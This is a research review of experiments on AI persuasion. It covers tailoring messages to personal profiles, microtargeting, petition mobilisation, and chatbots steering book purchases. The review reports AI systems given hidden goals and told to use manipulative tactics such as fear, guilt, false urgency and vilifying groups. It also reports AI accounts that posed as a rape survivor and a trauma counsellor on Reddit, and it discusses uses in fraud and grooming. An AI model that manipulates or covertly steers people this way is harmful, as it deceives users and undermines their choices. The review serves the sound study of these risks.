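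Advertisers must also connect a personality trait to a product. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, describe a system that stores links between personality traits and product features and uses them to build the prompt. The model then writes an advertisement around the features that should appeal to an anxious person, for example.

None of these methods needs a complete profile at the start, because a chatbot can adjust as the person answers. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated people played by another model. The persuader could not see the simulated people's profiles. When one of them complained that protests block traffic and bother their friends, the persuader switched from arguing from abstract principles to describing the practical effects of protest.

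### What changes in the message

A system can change the substance of a message, its wording or the circumstances of its delivery. It may raise different topics with different people, such as rent with a tenant and property tax with a homeowner, or choose a different argument about the same topic. It may also keep the argument but change the moral framing, presenting a recycling scheme to one person as fairness to future generations and to another as pride in a clean town.

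Two experiments separated some of these changes. Rahman and colleagues had an AI recommend a ranking of three company shares to 240 people. It could match its manner of speaking to the person's personality, or the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their circumstances and values, while the evidence and recommendation stayed the same. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had an assistant argue against experts' advice on an invented flood barrier. In some conversations, it explained the same arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobby. The researchers separately varied its warmth by adding greetings, praise and emojis.

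A system can easily change language, since one model can write in many languages. In the study by Wei and colleagues, 17 people talked to the chatbot in Mandarin and 7 in English. A system can also change who it appears to be. In the invented cases at the start, the widower's correspondent posed as a woman and the teenager's as a boy of her age. Finally, a system can choose when to write. Wei and colleagues mention an earlier project that used skin and mouse-movement signals to decide when to offer people help with a survey.

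A system can base any of these changes on a demographic label, such as "woman over 65", or on a reason the person has just given. With only the label, the system has to guess what matters to the person from what is common in that group, whereas the reason shows directly what the message has to address.

Joan is an invented 71-year-old who sings in a choir every Thursday. Her clinic wants her to have a flu vaccination. She has just told its chatbot that last year's jab gave her flu and kept her in bed for two days.

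*Generic version:* "Flu can make anyone seriously ill. The vaccine lowers your risk, and it is free at your local pharmacy this month. Please book an appointment."

This version is tailored to her profile: "Flu is more dangerous after 65, and it spreads easily in a rehearsal room. The vaccine lowers your risk and may help protect the rest of the choir. It is free at your local pharmacy this month. If you book for a Monday, any tiredness should be gone by Thursday."

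The version tailored to her reason reads, "I'm sorry you lost two days last year. The injection can't give you flu, because it contains no live virus. Tiredness and a slight temperature are common reactions and usually pass within a day or two. The vaccine lowers your risk of real flu, which often lasts longer. It is free at your local pharmacy this month, and you could pick a day with nothing planned afterwards."

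| Version | What changed | Datum that caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Warning about the risk after 65 | Her age, from the clinic's records |
| Profile | Rehearsal room and protecting the choir | Her hobby, from an earlier chat |
| Profile | Suggestion of a Monday | Her Thursday rehearsals, from an earlier chat |
| Reason | Sympathy and a description of side effects | The two days in bed she has just mentioned |
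| Reason | Explanation that the jab can't cause flu | Her belief that it did |
| Reason | Suggestion of a free day afterwards | The two days in bed she has just mentioned |

The profile version would suit almost any older choir singer, but it doesn't answer Joan's objection. The reason version uses only what she has just typed. So someone without a database can still tailor a message, as long as the other person keeps talking. A profile is more useful for the opening message, before the person has said anything.

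### Where tailoring goes wrong

Many personalisation errors start with a wrong inference about the user. Zhang and colleagues asked people to check the attributes that a model had extracted from conversations. Over half of the doubtful attributes were over-generalisations, such as recording that a user "is learning French" after one request for a translation. The model also mistook a fictional job application for the user's own history. Many such mistakes are easy to fix. In a small trial with 250 attributes, a second model flagged unsupported ones for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

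A system can use correct facts about a person where they are irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues found that models judged 20% to 40% more attributes relevant to a request than people did. In *OP-Bench* (2026), assistants retrieved stored facts unrelated to the question and then gave them too much weight. Even when Zhang and colleagues gave models relevant attributes, people judged the tailored reply no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases.

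Stereotypes cause more systematic errors. Zaman and Garimella examined the explanations their model generated for its guesses and found four recurring assumptions: that technical topics point to a man, technical skill to a Westerner, fluent English to an American, and contemporary interests to a young person. A system that relies on such guesses would write to a female Pakistani programmer as if she were an American man.

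Stored facts also go out of date, often without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. An assistant that then suggests a cycling route has missed that the injury makes the old fact out of date. In tests on 400 such situations, the best model answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly.

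Tailoring a message to a bad profile may be wasted effort. Han and colleagues found that persuaders gained little from inaccurate profiles, though their evidence comes from simulated people. In a real conversation, a wrong guess may do the persuader little harm if the other person corrects it, because the correction is new information.

Recipients may also notice that a message is tailored to them, but noticing does not reliably stop it from working. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the assistant announced that it would explain things "based on your background", which made it less persuasive when its tone was neutral. Participants in the study by Rahman and colleagues also noticed that the AI had adapted to them, yet arguments that fitted their circumstances and values still moved their rankings towards its recommendation. The results may differ because a person's values are directly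 relevant to how much investment risk to accept, while a hobby has nothing to do with whether a flood barrier needs a larger budget. When Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensors halfway through, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive afterwards, though they might have rated the later conversations lower anyway. Their opinions still moved towards the chatbot's position about as much as before.

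## How much tailoring adds to persuasion

A tailored message can persuade people for reasons unrelated to the tailoring. Joan might have booked her vaccination after any friendly message that mentioned a free appointment. To measure what tailoring adds, researchers have to compare the tailored message with a good message written for everyone. Much of the public worry is about microtargeting, which uses data about people to aim political or commercial messages at small groups or individuals. Experiments that compare microtargeted messages with good general ones mostly find that microtargeting adds little, with some exceptions.

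### Why the gain may be small

The gain from tailoring is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them, minus the average effect of the best single message sent to everyone. If τ(m, i) is the effect of message m on person i, then:

gain = average over i of [max over m of τ(m, i)] − max over m of [average over i of τ(m, i)]

The gain from tailoring is the average persuasive effect when each person gets the message that works best on them, minus the average effect of the single message that works best across everyone. If the same message is best for everyone, the gain is zero, however persuasive that message is.

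Suppose a city wants support for a new tram line, and half its residents drive while the other half take the bus. A message about lighter traffic raises support by 12 points among drivers and 6 among bus passengers. A message about shorter waits does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message raises support by an average of 9 points, whichever message the city picks. Sending each group the message that works better for it raises support by 12, so perfect targeting adds 3 points. A real system makes mistakes. If it picks the better message 70% of the time, the average is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 6 = 10.2 points, and targeting adds only 1.2.

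If the two groups react more alike, so that the right message moves people by 10 points and the wrong one by 8, most of the gain disappears:

| Effect of right and wrong message | One message for all | Perfect targeting | Targeting right 70% of the time | Gain at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 6 | 9 | 12 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 and 8 | 9 | 10 | 9.4 | 0.4 |

In this simple case, the gain from tailoring equals the difference in effect between the right and wrong message, multiplied by how far the share of correct choices is above one half. Tailoring adds nothing if the system is right half the time, and it works less well than sending everyone the same message if the system is right less often.

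The best single message can also combine arguments. In the first example, a message that mentions both traffic and waiting times might move each group by 11 points, so perfect targeting would add only 1 point. Long AI conversations containing dozens of claims can easily include arguments that suit different people.

Tailoring can only help if people react differently to the same messages, and in politics they often don't. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites a body of research in which political messages moved people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways. It also cites a large evaluation by Tappin and others that found a significant advantage for targeting, but the advantage depended on the issue.

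### Evidence for sizeable gains

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from advertising. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. For example, they asked GPT-3 to write one iPhone advertisement for an outgoing person and another for a quiet one. Outgoing people tended to prefer the first. In one study, people who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the extravert's advertisement, on a scale up to $1,000. Tailoring also worked for openness to experience, but not for agreeableness.

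Most of these studies compared messages written for different types of people. They show that a message matched to its reader does better than a mismatched one, which is not the gain defined above. The last study made the right comparison, between personalised and generic messages. Matz and colleagues invited back people who had taken a personality test six to nine months earlier, and 297 took part. ChatGPT wrote each of them advertisements for shoes and a weekend in Rome based on their most pronounced trait, and the researchers compared these with generic advertisements for the same products. They conclude from the whole series of studies that personalised messages are more influential. But the generic texts came from a one-line request for a short advertisement, so they were probably not the best single message available.

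*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the text matched their personality. Warnings about the targeting may not help much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings, and the targeted advertisements kept a persuasive advantage.

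Some field evidence also predates the era of chatbots. In Facebook experiments published in 2017 and cited by Rahman and colleagues, Sandra Matz and others found that advertisements matched to people's inferred personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. However, humans wrote the advertisements. Facebook's delivery system also influenced who saw each version, so differences between the audiences may explain part of the effect.

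The best-known result for conversations comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), in which 820 people held live debates with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, one side received basic demographic facts about the other. When GPT-4 had these facts, its opponents had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards its view than people who debated a human. The version published in 2025, with 900 participants, gives almost the same figure. If half of the people in human debates moved towards their opponent's view, this increase in odds would raise the share to about 65%.

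This comparison combines the effect of having an AI opponent with the effect of tailoring. Without the personal facts, GPT-4 still did better than humans, but by a smaller margin that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). Showing that the facts made the difference requires a direct comparison between GPT-4 with them and GPT-4 without them, because a statistically significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other.

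### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested tailoring on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some came from a model that saw only the user's post, while others also used a second model's guesses about the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts.

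In the draft results, tailored comments earned a delta about 18% of the time and generic AI comments about 17%, compared with roughly 3% for ordinary users. Tailoring made almost no difference, although people often cite the experiment as a demonstration of personalised persuasion. The comparison with ordinary users is loose because they chose which posts to answer and, unlike some of the AI accounts, did not invent identities to suit an argument.

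The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They objected that nobody had consented, that the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and that accounts had posed as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, among others. The researchers replied that telling users would have made the experiment impossible, that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that society needed to understand this kind of influence. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

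The researchers were right that volunteers who know about an experiment may behave differently. But some of the people they deceived were discussing painful personal subjects, and the invented life stories would count as manipulation under any of the definitions in the first section. The stories also made the experiment less informative, since a comment may have earned its delta for a false biography rather than its argument.

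### Evidence for small gains or none

Hackenburg and Margetts directly compared tailored and untailored messages in a study of 8,587 Americans. Most read one message of about 200 words from GPT-4 on one of four political issues, while a control group read nothing. The model had either no personal information about the reader, between one and nine correct facts, such as age, occupation and party, or the same number of incorrect ones. The table shows by how many percentage points each version moved opinion.

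| Issue | Incorrect facts | Correct facts | No facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.03 | 8.02 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.21 | 7.29 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 0.96 | 5.62 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 3.12 | 4.83 | 6.20 |

On average, correctly tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones. The overall difference could be due to chance, but on China and NATO the tailored messages were significantly less persuasive. Readers barely noticed the tailoring. Those who got a correctly tailored message were about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic one to say it would persuade someone somewhat like them.

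*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view in a generic message, a tailored message or one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. These generally shifted views by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message had no clear advantage. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they could have missed a gain as small as the 0.4 points in the tram example.

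Argyle and colleagues also summarised the main argument of each text in a sentence and compared the summaries. The tailored and generic messages differed in presentation but made largely the same arguments. If GPT-4 makes much the same argument whatever it knows about the reader, a message tailored to that reader is bound to be only slightly more persuasive, if at all, than one tailored to someone else.

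The *Levers* experiments were large enough to detect a small gain from tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues tailored through the prompt, the training data and the reward model. These methods added an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added about five times the average gain from tailoring.

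The figure of 0.43 measures the value of information the system has before the conversation starts. It leaves out much of what a chatbot can do with the person's replies, because the untailored chatbots could also read and answer them. If a participant typed that they were worried about their rent, both versions could respond to that worry. This kind of adaptation may explain part of the advantage conversations have over static messages, but comparing the two does not separate it from the other effects of a longer exchange.

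Without an untailored control group, researchers can easily overestimate the effect of tailoring. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of political experiments by Lin and others in which chatbots adapted to participants' stated preferences. When Lin and others analysed the conversations from the first three experiments afterwards, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. In the fourth, they gave some participants unpersonalised answers and found no significant difference.

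### Donations, investments and daily conversations

Studies from 2026 tested tailoring beyond political opinions. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short appeals for cancer charities and let them divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Humans wrote half of the appeals and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone very different from the reader.

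In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored appeals did not raise significantly more than generic ones, and false tailoring reduced donations. In the second, with 642, tailored appeals received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones. The gain from tailoring, averaged across human and AI writers, was about a quarter of a cent per appeal. Readers of the AI appeals rated the tailored and generic versions as equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7) and the falsely tailored ones lower (4.55).

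Rahman and colleagues found a much larger gain in their investment task. When the AI connected its arguments to people's circumstances and values, 59.2% of people changed their ranking of the three shares, compared with 35.0% when it did not. The odds of moving further towards the AI's recommendation roughly doubled. Matching the AI's manner of speaking to the person's personality had no reliable effect. The AI knew each person's initial ranking and reasons in every version, so the gain was in addition to any effect of knowing these. The researchers had picked shares with no obvious best order, which may have made people unusually responsive to which points the AI emphasised.

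Yazan and colleagues got the opposite result in their experiment on the flood barrier. The plain assistant, which was neither warm nor tailored, reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth, or only explaining the arguments through a person's job or hobby, weakened this effect by about 7 points out of 100. An assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the plain one. With every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

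In the five-day study of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but no more so if it had a profile of them or remembered earlier conversations. After the first day, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less willing to follow its advice than the control group, though the gap narrowed later. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on that first day, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off, regardless of what information it had. Over the five days, users of the chatbot with a memory revealed personal information at a faster-growing rate, which could give a persuader more information to use later. The study did not measure changes of opinion.

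The hidden sensors that Wei and colleagues tested seemed to make the chatbot much more persuasive. Before participants knew about the sensors, they rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it received their heart rate and pupil size, and 2.33 when it did not. Across the whole study, opinions moved towards the chatbot in 53% of conversations with the data and 26% without. But the study had just 24 participants, and only the chatbot with the data was instructed to adapt its tone. That chatbot also asked fewer questions, so a more assertive style might explain the result equally well.

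### Why the results disagree

The choice of comparison explains part of the disagreement, as two of the experiments show. On NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages tailored to correct facts about the reader did 4.7 points better than messages tailored to incorrect ones, but 2.8 points worse than generic messages. Without the generic messages, tailoring would have looked clearly successful. Similarly, incorrect tailoring lowered the ratings of AI donation appeals, but correct tailoring did not raise them above the generic level.

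Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. In one of their studies, Matz and colleagues showed 320 people a single version of each message. Matching raised people's ratings of the message but had no clear effect on how much they said they would pay or donate. In Rahman and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants reordered the shares, but tailoring did not change how likely they said they were to invest, or how much they liked or trusted the AI. Studies that rely on ratings can therefore overstate or miss tailoring's effect on decisions.

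Adding more facts to a profile does not seem to make messages more persuasive. Messages based on nine correct facts did no better than those based on one, and each extra fact was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. Even the *Levers* profiles, which included people's own reasons, added less than a point.

The kind of information may matter more than the amount. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that demographic facts should not help if people attach little importance to them, and that personality or moral values are a better basis for tailoring. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their experiment does not show that AI tailoring is ineffective in general. The contrast between the investment and flood-barrier studies fits Teeny and Matz's argument, since only the investment assistant used facts relevant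 to the decision. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, so a proper test would compare both kinds of information on the same decision.

Another possible explanation is that the models tailor badly. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or may assume that everyone in a group shares one typical opinion and so write stereotyped messages. They did not check the model's assumptions against readers' actual views. Newer models may do better, but the choice of model cannot fully explain the mixed results, because GPT-5.4 powered both the investment assistant, where tailoring helped, and the flood-barrier assistant, where it did harm.

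### Why fraud and grooming may be different

The political experiments measure average effects across a broad group of adults, and an average can hide large effects on a few people. If tailoring moved one person in fifty by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, close to the figure in *Levers*. That gain would disappoint a political campaign, but tailoring would still be useful to a criminal who could find the one person in fifty. No experiment described here has shown that such a strongly affected group exists, but none was designed to look for people who are lonely, confused or in debt.

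Offenders can also choose their targets instead of adapting their message. In the first tram example, a persuader who needs only the drivers can send them all the message about traffic and get 12 points without knowing anything else about them. A gang also loses little by sending someone the wrong message, because it contacts thousands of strangers and needs only the few who keep replying. A political campaign that makes the same mistake may lose a vote it could have won.

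Criminals can also use personal information for other purposes. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 not to mention readers' details and to use them only to choose its arguments, tone and style. A fraudster may name someone's bank to make a message look genuine. In the invented case of the 14-year-old girl, the adult uses her age to decide whom to impersonate. We can learn little about either use from experiments on policy arguments.

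There is little evidence on how age affects tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages moved people aged 46 or older significantly more than younger people. Age was the only one of the six characteristics they examined that showed a significant difference, and six tests carry about a one-in-four chance of at least one false positive. The finding also compares older readers with younger ones, so it does not show that tailored messages worked better than generic ones on the older group. Only 15 of the 240 people in the investment study were 65 or over, and none of these experiments included children.

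None of this shows that tailoring works better in fraud or grooming than in politics. People who badly need company or money may respond to a generic approach, in which case tailoring would add little there too.

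## From changed opinions to actions, and the use of manipulative tactics

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure what people say they think. An opinion leads to an action only if the person has a chance to act and thinks the action worth the trouble. Suppose a chatbot argues for better conditions on pig farms. One listener moves from 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale of support, which is a large change, but still opposes the reform and signs nothing. Another stays at 90 but signs a petition because the chatbot asked and the form was on the screen. A study of opinions would detect an effect only on the first person, and a study of signatures only on the second. Political scientists therefore distinguish between changing people's minds and mobilising those who already agree.

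People can also find advice convincing without acting on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, differences that could be due to chance. The AI had instructions to advise, not to persuade, and the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. The experiment therefore can't show that an AI trying to raise donations would have failed, but it does show that ratings of how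 convincing a message is can be a poor guide to behaviour.

### Real petitions and small donations

Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues measured actions directly in the two experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. The participants were 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both experiments. They talked for about seven minutes with an AI that tried to get them to sign a petition, except for a control group, who talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. The petitions were real ones from established campaign groups, on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign group. The researchers counted only people who completed every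 step.

The conversation raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (8,000 participants, September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (9,950 participants, March 2026). The second experiment used newer models, but it also used different instructions and some different petitions, so the larger effect does not show that the models had become more persuasive.

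The effects on money were real but small. In the first experiment, participants who had talked with the persuasive AI gave the campaign group 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money they had raised with that group when offered the chance to switch it to another charity. In a tedious task where they could click up to 100 times to earn donations, they made 2.3 more clicks, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

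### Why the most convincing versions did not win the most signatures

The researchers found no clear link between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it won. The first experiment compared 15 versions, which combined five models with three kinds of instructions. The correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight versions in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

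These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so they do not mean that people sign petitions regardless of what they believe. They are also imprecise, since by a standard calculation a correlation of 0.05 across 15 points is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5. The more persuasive evidence is that information affected opinions and signatures differently. Versions from which people said they had learned more changed opinions more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but did not win more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16).

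The second experiment compared eight strategies:

| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Rise in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combination | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Concrete plan | Settle when, where and how the person would act | 21.2 |
| Growing commitment | Move from shared values to a stated intention and a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotion | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 |
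| Identity | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Regret | Have the person imagine regretting that they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact | Explain what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Facts | Give evidence about the issue itself | 16.2 |

Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to win signatures. It still worked, and the best strategy beat it by only 7.5 points. The choice of strategy mattered far more for opinions, where the largest effect was over ten times the smallest. For simple actions, getting someone into the conversation and asking them to act may matter more than the technique. That would also help explain the weak correlations, since there is little variation to predict when versions win similar numbers of signatures.

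### Mobilising people who already agree

The AI affected signing mostly among people who had supported the petition before the conversation, and affected opinions mostly among everyone else. The researchers found that this was not because supporters' opinions had no room to rise on the seven-point scale. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, studies that measure only opinions will miss much of the effect AI can have on people who already agree but have not yet acted.

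The same could be true of harmful causes. A group that wants people to send it money or harass an opponent might gain more by urging its sympathisers to act than by arguing with its critics. It could do this even with an AI that can't change anyone's mind, as long as it could find those sympathisers.

The experiments do not show that a short chat could get a sympathiser to do something dangerous. Signing a petition is legal, takes little time and carries almost no risk, and many people approve of it. Someone recruited to violence must risk prison or death and overcome their own moral objections. The participants who signed may have needed only a reminder, and there is no reason to assume that sympathisers with a violent cause are equally close to acting. The researchers say that their results may not extend to behaviour that demands more of people.

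### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether instructing an AI to manipulate makes it more successful. They used the company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In the public policy experiments, participants considered a national issue such as police use of facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer known side effects.

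Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- **Told to manipulate.** The AI had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- **Given only a goal.** The AI had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was told not to deceive or invent information.
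- **Control.** Participants turned over cards containing short arguments that mostly favoured one side, and did not talk with an AI.

After at least five exchanges, or after reading the cards, participants gave their position again. The researchers counted a view as flipped if the person started on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint. They counted it as strengthened if the person started neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

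Participants could then act on their decision by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or giving up part of a bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants learned this only afterwards. The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts.

| Outcome | Cards | AI given only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
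|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: choice flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: choice strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
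| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had its largest effects in finance, where it nearly doubled the share of people who switched funds. Its effects on actions were much smaller. Of the six actions, only signing the petition and investing the bonus increased by more than chance would explain. Participants who invested the bonus were backing whichever plan they had settled on, so the increase shows greater confidence in that plan, but not necessarily obedience to the AI.

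In health, the AI given only a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. The cards may have been unusually effective there because they took the form of reviews from other users. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. All of these figures compare the AI with a one-sided text, so they probably understate its effect relative to balanced information or no information.

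The results also varied by country. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to act, so beliefs and actions diverged here too. These comparisons combine the AI groups with the control group, so they show that people in India signed and paid more often, but not that the AI influenced them more.

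### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

The researchers used another language model to check every reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, blaming or vilifying a group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt either their sources of information or their own perception. The model flagged at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the AI given only a goal. Even so, the two AIs did about equally well on all four policy outcomes.

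Across the three domains, the AI told to manipulate did significantly better than the other AI on only 3 of the 12 outcomes, one in finance and two in health. All three were stated preferences, not actions. The researchers did not count tactics in finance or health, so it is unknown whether the better results there came with more manipulation.

One likely reason is that both versions argued for one side throughout the conversation. If people are persuaded mostly by the arguments and the lack of counterarguments, adding fear or guilt may make little difference. Some tactics may also put people off. Participants were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it vilified a group or sowed doubt about sources. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. The AI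 may also have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

The counts are also uncertain. The checking model was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Such errors would make any real relationship between tactics and success look weaker than it is.

A smaller experiment also found that giving an AI a hidden goal matters more than giving it psychological tactics. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss imaginary financial and emotional problems with an AI. In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the AI had a hidden goal and in 41.5% when it also had a list of tactics, compared with 12.8% when its goal was to help. In the financial problems, the figure was about 60% when the AI had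 a hidden goal, with or without the tactics. Because the choices were hypothetical, the experiment is weak evidence of how often people would accept a real loss.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. In this study of 120 people, more intensely manipulative messages produced higher scores on an index of vulnerability. But the index combines compliance with emotional reactions and changes in trust, so a frightening message could raise someone's score without changing what they did. The study is therefore weaker evidence about decisions than the Google DeepMind results.

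Flattery in a text can also mislead people about the text's effects. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make economic decisions, such as how to divide money between investments. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the option a person already favoured than against it. This advice brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, probably because the AI still supplied useful facts and some counterarguments. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the advice to push such people further apart. A version with stronger flattery brought choices together less, but did not drive people further apart than having no AI.

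Testing only a model's text can therefore show how often the model uses manipulative tactics, but not how well they work. A model that uses few obvious tactics could still be highly persuasive, and constant appeals to guilt could persuade hardly anyone. Counting the tactics is useful because manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, but developers that set risk thresholds for manipulation also need to measure what people do in response. Using simulated users instead of people may distort even the count. In Google DeepMind's simulated conversations about policy, the AI told to manipulate used the tactics in 64.5% of its replies, about twice the rate with real participants.

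### Steering what people buy

Shopping lets researchers observe choices with small but real consequences. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote, so about 20% of people would choose a promoted book by chance.

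| How people shopped | Chose a promoted book |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search with promoted books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed promoted books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Using a chatbot made little difference unless it was instructed to persuade. The warning and labels did not reduce its influence by a statistically significant amount. Only 22.3% of people who talked with the chatbot noticed any bias when it was openly persuasive, and 14.6% when its aim was hidden.

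Much of the persuasion seems to have come from talking down the alternatives. The chatbot raised doubts about books it was not promoting, or described them briefly and flatly. Persuasion succeeded more often when the chatbot used either tactic, or when it tailored its description of a promoted book to the reader. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so they can't be sure which ones caused the choices. The chatbot rarely invented facts outright. A check for false statements, fear or guilt would miss most of this behaviour, because each description can look harmless until someone compares it with the others.

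Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest in the promoted books. The result also means that most people in every group valued their book at less than a dollar, and steering someone between two books they hardly care about is much easier than talking them out of their savings. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked with a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group.

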